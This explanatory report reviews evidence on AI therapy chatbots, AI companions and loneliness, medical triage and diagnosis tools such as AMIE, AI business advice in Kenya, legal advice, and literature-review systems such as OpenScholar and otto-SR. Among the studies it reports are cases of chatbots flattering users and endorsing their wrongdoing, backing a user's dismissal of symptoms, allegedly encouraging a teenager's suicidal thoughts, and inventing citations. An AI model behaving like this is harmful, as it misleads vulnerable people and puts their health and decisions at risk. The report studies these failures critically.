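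Transferring these users to a person would be much harder than transferring a customer with a faulty product. Suppose detection software catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 800 million users, it would flag about 9 million a week, and only 12% of those would be at risk. It would also miss 120,000 people who were at risk. A stricter setting would flag fewer people but miss more of those in danger. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its software sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were, and that its safeguards needed to be more reliable in long conversations. It later reported that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult, long conversations.

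Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had made him harmfully dependent on them and that one had posed as a therapist. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so her case will not produce a verdict on why he died. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

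Nobody disputes that both boys died or that they had talked to chatbots at length. Transcripts alone can't prove the allegation that the boys would have lived without the chatbots. But transcripts can show whether a reply was dangerous, and a company should fix a dangerous reply whether or not it caused a death.

Researchers don't know how often chatbots do harm. Diel, Torous, Cuijpers and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the subject in August 2026 and listed 22 kinds of harm, but could not say how common they were, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). Researchers can't ethically ask suicidal people to use an untested chatbot to find out. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) instead describes repeated tests in which simulated patients talk to several AI therapists, including a popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI.

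### Companionship and loneliness

People also turn to chatbots for company without thinking of it as treatment. Among American adult internet users, 27% have significant emotional or social uses for AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026). OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious.

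The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study it published in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Most were not isolated, since about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, more young people rated the quality of their AI companionship as middling than as high or low.

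In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, but this doesn't show that AI made them lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. A made-up example shows how large the difference could be even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 20% of young people are lonely, and an AI companion is used by 50% of the lonely and 29% of the others. About a third of all young people would then use one, as in the survey, and 30% of users would be lonely, compared with 15% of non-users. Gallup's researchers also say that their findings don't show which explanation is right.

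An experiment can test whether using AI affects loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, spent more time socialising and met more people face to face. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Some said they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to AI.

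Most participants (84%) said they used AI most often for productivity, so the experiment doesn't show how companion chatbots affect lonely people. It does raise the possibility that an assistant affects loneliness without ever discussing feelings, because someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a bicycle might otherwise have asked a neighbour.

### What the law restricts

American states have started to regulate AI therapy and AI companions. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for paperwork and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. New York and California require companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

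The Illinois law applies to services offered as therapy, so it doesn't stop people from telling ChatGPT about their depression. It therefore restricts a program like Therabot, which has been through a clinical trial, more than a general assistant that doesn't promise to treat anyone. The law's supporters can reply that calling something therapy leads patients to expect a professional who is responsible for them, and patients may stop looking for one if a machine seems to fill the role.

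Federal rules create a similar difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. On 6 November 2025 the FDA, which had not yet authorised any generative AI product for mental health, discussed such products with a committee of outside advisers. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for adults with depression, then riskier versions, such as one sold without a prescription. Its advice was not binding. In January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on general wellness products, under which it largely leaves low-risk products alone if they make no claims about disease.

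A company can therefore avoid much of the scrutiny by promising to relieve stress rather than to treat anxiety, even if the same people would use the product. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the app closed largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Therabot's developers were still testing it in August 2026, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

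### Compared with no care

Supporters of AI therapy often argue that most users would otherwise get no care. Care is scarce. Jacobson says that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, get even minimally adequate treatment. Besides shortages of money and staff, another obstacle is that many people feel they don't need treatment or want to handle the problem themselves, though some of them may be willing to talk to an AI.

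This reply makes the waiting list a better comparison than it first seemed. Someone with no prospect of seeing a therapist needs to know whether Therabot is better than nothing, not whether it equals a therapist. Therabot's trial is good evidence that it was better than nothing, but staff watched over its users, and people who download an ordinary chatbot don't have that supervision. People who can't see a therapist may also have other options, such as a self-help course, which can't encourage anyone's delusions. In the Swedish trial, a course without any feedback did about as well as one with it.

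Some users would have seen a therapist if they hadn't had a chatbot. Let b be the average benefit of a chatbot over no care, t the benefit of a therapist over no care, and s the share of users who give up a therapist for the chatbot. Those users gain b but lose t, so the average change across all users is

b − s·t.

If b is 0.4 standard deviations, as in the reviews on depression, and t is 0.8, users are better off on average as long as fewer than half of them give up a therapist. If one in five gives up a therapist, the average gain is 0.24 standard deviations. But if a chatbot helps as little as it helped the new mothers, b is close to zero, and even a few people giving up a therapist would leave users worse off on average. The formula also counts a death as one more bad score, which few people would accept.

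Whether people keep using a program also matters. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* reports that up to 96% of users drop out of digital programs without human guidance, and predicts that generative chatbots will hold users' interest better. Therabot's users kept using it, but they were in a trial, and the app prompted them every day for a month.

### The rest of a therapist's work

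The trials mostly tested the teaching part of therapy, in which someone explains an exercise, encourages the patient to do it and comments on how it went. A machine that did this well could save therapists a lot of time. In courses like the Swedish one, a therapist spends about 20 minutes a week on feedback for each patient, or ten hours for 30 patients. Heinz imagines a therapist assigning a patient to face something frightening, and a chatbot helping while the patient does it. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a small 2026 study, students in group therapy used a CBT chatbot whose conversations their therapists could monitor. The software would have alerted the therapists to harmful replies, but it found none.

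Chatbots are worse at deciding which exercise a particular person needs. When researchers scored chatbot sessions on a scale designed for human therapists, the chatbots were strong on empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). Perryman (2026), in *AI Chatbots Show Promise in Therapy, But Can They Deliver Personalised Care?*, also describes their performance as inconsistent. A therapist has to notice when the exercises aren't working, and sometimes that the diagnosis was wrong. Trials that assign everyone the same program for three to nine weeks hardly test these skills.

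A therapist must also decide whether a patient who talks about dying is safe to go home, and answer for that decision. In the Therabot trial, staff were ready to step in when participants talked about dying. The Swedish researchers excluded people with severe depression, a significant risk of suicide or a suicide attempt in the previous three months.

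## Is AI advice good enough to act on?

People who ask for advice usually have a decision to make, such as whether to go to hospital, sign a lease or cut a price. The advice helps if they decide better than they would have without it. A correct answer doesn't guarantee this, because the person may misunderstand or ignore it. Many people already rely on chatbots for such decisions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used one for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

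For advice to work, the person has to mention the facts that matter, the assistant has to draw the right conclusion from them, and the person has to pick out and follow the right part of the reply. Let i, m and u be the chances of these steps going well, each assuming that the earlier ones did. The chance that the advice leads to a good decision is then

i × m × u.

Suppose, for illustration, that users describe their case fully 70% of the time, the model gives the right advice for a fully described case 95% of the time, and users pick out the right advice 50% of the time. The advice would then work about 33% of the time. A perfect model would raise this only to 35%, while users who picked out the right advice 75% of the time would raise it to about 50%. Tests that give a model a complete description of a case and mark its answer measure only the second of these three rates.

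### An AI that takes the patient's history

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system from Google, asks patients for the facts it needs, as a doctor does. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained it partly on simulated consultations with an AI patient, using an automated critic's comments to improve its replies. Trained actors then played patients in 159 cases, each consulting both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialist doctors rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including measures of how well it communicated.

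AMIE diagnosed cases more accurately than the doctors because it interpreted the facts better; the doctors were just as good at collecting them. When AMIE worked from a transcript of a doctor's consultation, its diagnosis was about as accurate as when it had asked the questions itself. Some of its higher ratings may be due to the text chat, which doctors seldom use for consultations. AMIE did less well in simulations with patients whose English was poor.

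*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients. A hundred people with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted by text with AMIE up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched over a video link, ready to stop the conversation. No doctor had to stop one, but doctors added something on three occasions, once to correct AMIE after it told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future. Eight weeks after the appointments, researchers looked up the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who attended. AMIE had listed the right diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases and put it first in 55.

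Other doctors, who didn't know who had written what, judged AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as good and as safe as those of the clinic's staff, but found the staff's plans more practical and more cost-effective. The staff received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before seeing the patient, which makes the comparison a little less clear. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses it was judged against. But it also did well in the 46 cases where a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

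Everyone in the Boston study talked to AMIE, so we can't tell whether it helped them make better decisions or recover faster. Clinic staff had also ruled out emergencies beforehand. Google reports that AMIE matched 21 primary care doctors in managing illnesses over several visits, but the patients were again actors. We should learn more from a larger trial announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026). It compares AI with standard practice among patients of the American provider Included Health and has not yet reported results.

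### When patients ask for themselves

Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom do so without a doctor's supervision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read short medical scenarios and said what was probably wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, and they were no better than the comparison group at naming a relevant condition or choosing the right level of care.

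The transcripts show that both users and models made mistakes. People left out details that a doctor would have asked about, and the models often answered anyway, much as they did when Laban and Hayashi gave them instructions in pieces. When a model did mention the right condition, it often listed wrong ones too, and the user had to guess which to believe. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

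Bean and colleagues also tested the models with simulated users, which did better than the real ones. This is a reason to be cautious about AMIE's results with actors, although AMIE asks more questions than the models in this trial did. Those models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. A newer model may ask for missing details more often, but a user can still pick the wrong suggestion from its reply.

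In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises people how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested it on written cases. According to *CARE-Bench*, it recommended too little urgency in 52% of clear emergencies and too much in 65% of cases that people could safely have handled at home. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that some of these failures result from how researchers put the questions. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Missing an emergency is also a more serious error than prompting a needless visit, because it can kill the person rather than waste their afternoon.

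An assistant can gather more of the relevant facts if developers have it lead the conversation. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, with 802 American adults who were about to see a doctor. Some talked to a Google model with minimal instructions, and the others talked to the same model with instructions to ask about their health, explain what to expect at the visit and help them choose which questions to raise. Among people who answered a survey afterwards, 74% of the guided group felt prepared, compared with 57% of the other group. Doctors who reviewed a sample of completed conversations judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of the guided conversations and 51% of the others.

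The doctors' ratings had no significant correlation with the users' own. Users evidently can't tell whether a doctor would find their preparation thorough, so companies that rely on user ratings to improve their assistants may miss medical faults. Users answered the follow-up survey two weeks later for only 95 conversations, too few to say much about whether the appointments went better. The task was also fairly safe, because everyone was planning to see a doctor anyway.

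### Advice to doctors

Doctors know which facts matter and should be better at judging a model's reply. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and 74% for those who had only the normal sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which suggests that the doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers.

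The cases were already written out, so the doctors didn't have to get the facts from a patient. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation. The data are compatible with effects from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions with help from a model. The researchers had not told them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model's help made the doctors more accurate overall but led some to accept its mistakes. A doctor who always follows a model that is right 86% of the time will also be right 86% of the time, which is an improvement only if the doctor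 would otherwise have done worse.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found a better way to combine the two. The study followed 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. About half of the clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check their notes as they worked. It showed a green tick if it found nothing wrong, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red warning for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but the decision remained theirs.

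Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that without the tool, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes.

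Getting clinicians to use the advice took a lot of work. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. Penda also considered running the checks when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In the final version, the checks ran whenever the clinician finished a section of the notes. Even so, the tool's effect grew after managers began encouraging clinicians to use it.

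Whether patients benefited is less certain. When the clinics telephoned them later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Most patients recover from minor illnesses even after a mistake, so this measure would miss many real improvements in care. But the reviewing doctors saw only the records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. Errors in taking patients' histories fell the most, by 32%, and fuller notes would make the most difference there. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

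### Choosing among suggestions

A clinician with a red warning has one specific problem to consider, while someone who asks how to make more money may get five plausible suggestions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. They randomly gave half of the owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other half links to business training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

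On average, the adviser made no clear difference to revenue and profit. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser. Those performing above it may have gained over 15%. The loss is better established, since the gain in the working paper narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

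The two groups sent the adviser similar numbers of messages on similar subjects and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from a business's questions which group it belonged to, and it did no better than guessing. The groups differed in which suggestions they carried out. Weaker businesses with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising among their recent changes. Stronger businesses reported more specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

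One of the weaker businesses sold milk and had lost some customers after passing on a supplier's price increase. In the chat log that Otis and colleagues published, the adviser suggested smaller quantities, a free litre with every ten, credit for regular customers and an occasional two-for-one offer. When the owner later asked what else to sell, the adviser proposed dairy products such as yoghurt and cheese. The owner tried yoghurt, which failed, and the adviser then suggested making cheese.

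Any of this advice could suit some shop, but a seller with thin margins has little room for discounts. Suppose a shop buys milk for 50 shillings a litre and sells it for 60. A 10% discount cuts the profit on each litre from 10 shillings to 4, so the shop must sell two and a half times as much milk to make the same profit. An owner who knows the business well will probably see this. The AI adviser had only the information the owner typed, and its instructions were to offer three to five strategies each time, so the owner had to work out which ones suited the shop.

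This may explain why the weakest owners gained least in Kenya, when less skilled customer service agents gained most from AI in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A service agent gets suggestions for one customer's problem, and most are useful. The suggestions in Kenya varied more in quality, so judgement mattered more. This explanation fits the evidence, but Otis and colleagues reached it after seeing the results, by exploring the owners' descriptions of what they had changed. Some struggling owners may also have been able to try only discounts and advertisements, if the better ideas needed money.

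The losses occurred even though the owners had been warned at the start that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and that they should think carefully about what to follow. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to use AI advice well, and that there is some evidence that human coaches can help those who lack it. He estimates that the AI adviser costs a few dollars per person once it has been developed. Adding a coach would cost more, but might still make sense if it turned a 10% loss into a gain.

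### Taking the user's side

Quarrels are harder to advise on because the assistant hears only one side. Assistants also tend to agree with users or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done 50% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had voted that the user was in the wrong, the models took the user's side 51% of the time.

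Reddit voters can be wrong too, and strangers may be harsher than a good friend would be. Experiments on the effects of flattery depend less on who was right. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that disagreed more readily. Afterwards, those who had used the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This may be partly because the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or how they might see things.

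Everyone in the experiment talked to one of the two models, so some of the difference may come from the more critical model making people less certain. The researchers asked about intentions immediately after the chat and didn't check whether anyone apologised. But people rated the flattering model's replies about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, so training on users' preferences can reward flattery.

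Flattery can be dangerous when the question is medical. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested chatbots that advise people where to seek care. After a chatbot had correctly told simulated users to get help, they played down a symptom without giving any new medical information. When one user suggested that an infection might just be wearing off, the chatbot agreed that it could be and called this "wonderful news". Another chatbot refused seven times to say whether waiting until morning was safe, but never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon. A frightened person who wants permission to stay at home might well keep asking until the answer changes.

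### Who answers for bad advice

Non-experts have the same problem judging legal advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people. Participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, and about equally willing when they did. They could tell the two apart only somewhat better than chance. The experiments didn't measure whether acting on the advice would have won a case, but the results suggest that people would readily act on bad legal advice from an assistant.

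Supervision differed widely between the medical studies. In Boston a doctor watched every conversation in full, which is reassuring in a first trial but saves no labour. At Penda the AI checked the clinician's work, and the clinician decided how to respond to its warnings. This arrangement adds little work and keeps a trained person responsible for the patient. It also improved the work of clinicians with less training than doctors, though we can't tell from the study whether the weakest of them gained most. The Kenyan business owners had no one to check the AI's advice, and those who most needed a second opinion were probably the least able to afford one.

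When a company's chatbot gives wrong advice, the company may have to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the man about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

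Someone who gets bad medical advice from a general assistant would have a harder case. Moffatt had a screenshot, a written policy that contradicted it and a loss he could calculate from two fares. A patient who stayed at home with chest pain would have to show that the advice was negligent, that they would otherwise have gone to hospital, and that going sooner would have helped.

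## Can AI search and summarise the scientific literature?

Someone who asks an assistant a scientific question can at least open the papers that the answer cites, whereas people who ask for medical or legal advice often can't check the answer. But this helps only if the papers exist and support the claims attributed to them, and if the assistant hasn't missed others that would change the answer.

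Early systems often cited papers that didn't exist. In November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, and withdrew it three days later. Galactica generated text from what it had learned in training, without looking up papers, and users soon got it to produce convincing but false articles with invented references. Other developers built software that found papers first and then wrote about them. *Automating the practice of science* describes Elicit, an early example, as helping researchers extract relevant information from the literature. PaperQA2, from 2024, used GPT-4o to rank and summarise what it found before answering.

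### From a question to a cited answer

In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) describe each step of a system that answers questions from 45 million open-access papers. They split the papers into 234 million passages of about 250 words. A program then turned each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.

The system turns a user's question into a list of numbers too, and looks for the passages whose lists are closest to it. A common way to compare a question q with a passage p is to multiply the matching numbers and add up the results:

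similarity = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ.

If the lists had only two numbers, a question with the list (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 with the passage (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with the passage (0.1, 0.9). This method can match a question about heart attacks with a paper that only calls them myocardial infarctions.

OpenScholar takes the 100 closest passages. A language model also turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and the system runs a web search limited to academic sites. A second program then processes the question together with each candidate passage and scores the passage's relevance. This works better than comparing two lists made separately, but is far too slow for 234 million passages. The system favours papers with many citations, takes at most three passages from any one paper and gives the ten best passages to the language model.

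The model drafts an answer in which each citation points to a particular passage. It then writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that a topic is missing, and searches again if a comment calls for more evidence. After revising the draft, it checks whether the passages support the claims and adds missing citations.

A mistake at any of these steps can make the answer wrong. Suppose someone asks whether afternoon coffee keeps people over 65 awake, and the best evidence is a trial in which older people who seldom drank coffee slept 40 minutes less after taking a caffeine tablet. If the system searches only for "coffee", it may miss the trial. If the full text is behind a paywall, the system gets only the abstract, which may not mention that the participants seldom drank coffee. The ranking program may place a vague sentence from another paper's introduction above the trial's results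 because its wording is closer to the question. Even with the right passage, the model may write that afternoon coffee shortens older people's sleep by 40 minutes, which overstates what the trial found.

The final check would catch this overstatement only if the passage described the participants. If the system had only the abstract, the claim would appear to match its source. The check also can't detect that a journal retracted the trial's paper after the system collected it. OpenScholar's tests used papers up to January 2023, so a paper retracted after that would have looked sound. A developer can reduce this risk by looking up every cited paper in a database of retractions.

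### How good are the answers?

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on nearly 3,000 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. For 100 computer science questions, experts had listed what a good answer should contain, and a language model marked the answers against these lists. OpenScholar scored 51 out of 100 with a small model trained for the task and 58 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 45, and PaperQA2 scored 46. PaperQA2 may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers couldn't give it papers that require a licence.

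Without retrieval, GPT-4o invented 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine. Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026), a press release for the version of the study published in *Nature* in February 2026, gives the range as about 78% to 90%. OpenScholar with the small model invented none, as one would expect from a system that cites passages it has just retrieved. The GPT-4o figures don't show how often current assistants invent papers, because current assistants can search the web before they answer.

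A real paper may still fail to support the claim next to it. To measure this, Asai and colleagues combined two rates. Recall, R, is the share of claims needing a citation that have adequate support, and precision, P, is the share of citations that support their claim and are needed. The combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both rates are high. On the computer science questions, OpenScholar scored 48% with the small model and 40% with GPT-4o. Those scores are low for a system whose citations are all real, but the measure is strict. It marks a sentence as unsupported even when the citation in the next sentence covers it. Ranking made a large difference. Without the second ranking program, the small model's score fell from 48% to 28%.

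Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers to 108 questions with answers that other experts had spent an average of 56 minutes writing. None of them judged answers to their own questions.

| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 51% | 12% | 37% |
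| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% |

The scientists liked OpenScholar's answers mainly because they covered more. The answers were at least twice as long as the experts', but length doesn't explain the result. When the researchers shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the length of the experts', the scientists still preferred OpenScholar's answer or called a tie in 75% of cases.

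These preferences are weaker evidence of accuracy, as was users' approval of the health assistants. The scientists spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little to open many of the cited papers. They also preferred the GPT-4o version more often than the small model, although the GPT-4o version's citations scored lower on the same questions, at 38% against 43%. Some complained that OpenScholar cited outdated papers or missed the most representative ones.

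A general web search may be a worse starting point than a collection of papers. University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) quotes Akari Asai as saying that, in an early experiment, a model paired with Google's search data might cite only one paper, cite papers that weren't the most relevant, or pick a blog post at random.

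### Reviews that must find everything

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, using rules set in advance, whereas a researcher who wants to learn about a subject can manage with ten good papers. Reviewers search several databases, read the titles and abstracts, then read the full text of whatever might qualify. They copy out the data, judge whether flaws in each study could have biased its results, and often combine the results statistically. Two people commonly do several of these steps independently and then compare their decisions. Doctors and policymakers rely on such reviews, especially those of Cochrane, an international organisation known for its strict methods.

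*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) presented otto-SR, a system that uses language models for much of the work of a systematic review. In a test on 32,357 records from five reviews, it kept 96.7% of the relevant studies (its sensitivity) and rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity). Researchers with graduate-level training, working in pairs, kept 81.7% of the relevant studies and rejected 98.1% of the irrelevant ones. In extracting data from studies, otto-SR was 93.1% accurate and the researchers were 79.7% accurate.

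At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 records of which 100 were relevant, otto-SR would keep about 97 relevant studies and 208 irrelevant ones. The researchers would keep about 82 relevant studies and 188 irrelevant ones. A person could check otto-SR's 305 records fairly quickly, but would have to go through the other 9,695 to find the three relevant studies it missed.

Cao also reported that otto-SR had reproduced and updated a whole issue of Cochrane reviews in two days. The issue contained 12 reviews, and the developers estimate that the same work would take people about 12 work-years. A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra 50 may be newer studies picked up by the update rather than ones the original reviewers overlooked. With the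 new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost significance.

The later abstract no longer gives the two-day figure. It reports that two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified the data behind the new results, so the two days probably cover only the automated work. Justin Clark of Bond University, quoted in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025), objected that otto-SR did only two of the big tasks in a review and did not design it, search for studies, judge their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The later version adds judgements about bias, which agreed closely with the reference judgements for two of the three checklists it used.

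Another weakness of the comparison with published reviews is that Cochrane reviews list the studies they include, and a language model may have seen those lists in training. *Large language models for systematic reviews* examined how researchers report such tests and found that the reports often omit the details needed to judge whether this happened. Memorising the lists can't explain how otto-SR found studies that weren't on them, but it could have raised the sensitivity score.

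### What other teams found

A separate team also found that models can miss fewer studies than people. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models on 23 Cochrane reviews. In the first test, on 800 records, the best model caught every relevant study, while the best human caught 77.5%. The researchers had balanced relevant and irrelevant records in that test, but relevant studies are usually rare in a real search.

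High sensitivity is easy to achieve at the expense of specificity, since a program that kept everything would never miss a study. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a two-year evaluation, found that AI kept at least 99% of the relevant studies when screening full texts but rejected only 6% to 22% of the irrelevant ones. The researchers had deliberately set it to avoid missing studies, but people would still have had to read most of the irrelevant papers.

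Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, got weaker results with a commercial product, Nested Knowledge. They used it to redo a review of the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer that another team had completed without AI. The AI kept 251 abstracts, compared with the human team's 89, and staff rejected 192 of the 251. At the full-text stage it identified only 17 of the 61 relevant papers, though the researchers had to improvise a method because the product had no function for this step. On average it extracted 73% of the data correctly. It didn't invent any data, but it got a quarter of the cost figures wrong.

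Choosing studies is also hard for AI agents that can search for themselves. MetaSyn, a 2026 test, gives agents the selection rules of 442 published reviews and a collection of about 140,000 articles, some of which look suitable but break the rules. According to *The 52.7% Problem* (2026), a blog post about the test, the search step could reach 90.9% of the right studies, but the agents were unreliable at selecting them.

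Knowledgespeak, a publishing news site, reports that many evaluations of review tools rely on studies by the tools' own developers, and that Cochrane wants independent ones. In 2026 Cochrane chose two products, Nested Knowledge and Laser AI, from 48 submissions for its own trial, with results due late that year. It had shortlisted otto-SR but did not choose it. According to Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the trial compares people working alone with partly and fully automated methods on 10 to 15 updates of real reviews. It also repeats the fully automated tasks ten times in a day to see whether the results change.

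Cochrane based some of its pass marks on a survey of what users expect, and these marks seem to be higher than what people achieve. It will drop a tool that finds less than 90% of the data it should. An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), found that people working alone scored 86.5% and people checking an AI's work scored 89.4%, so both would fail. A strict standard is reasonable for a machine whose mistakes could spread through hundreds of reviews, but a tool can fail it and still be an improvement on people working alone.

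### Invented references in published papers

Retrieval prevents invented references only if people use it and keep its citations intact. In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported at least 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues found them by running the company's detection software on 4,841 papers (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). A month earlier they had found 50 invented references in papers under review for another conference, ICLR.

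Many of these references resemble real ones. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes titles and authors combined from several publications, slightly altered titles, and first names guessed from initials. A reviewer who knows the field may recognise the authors and subject and not check the reference.

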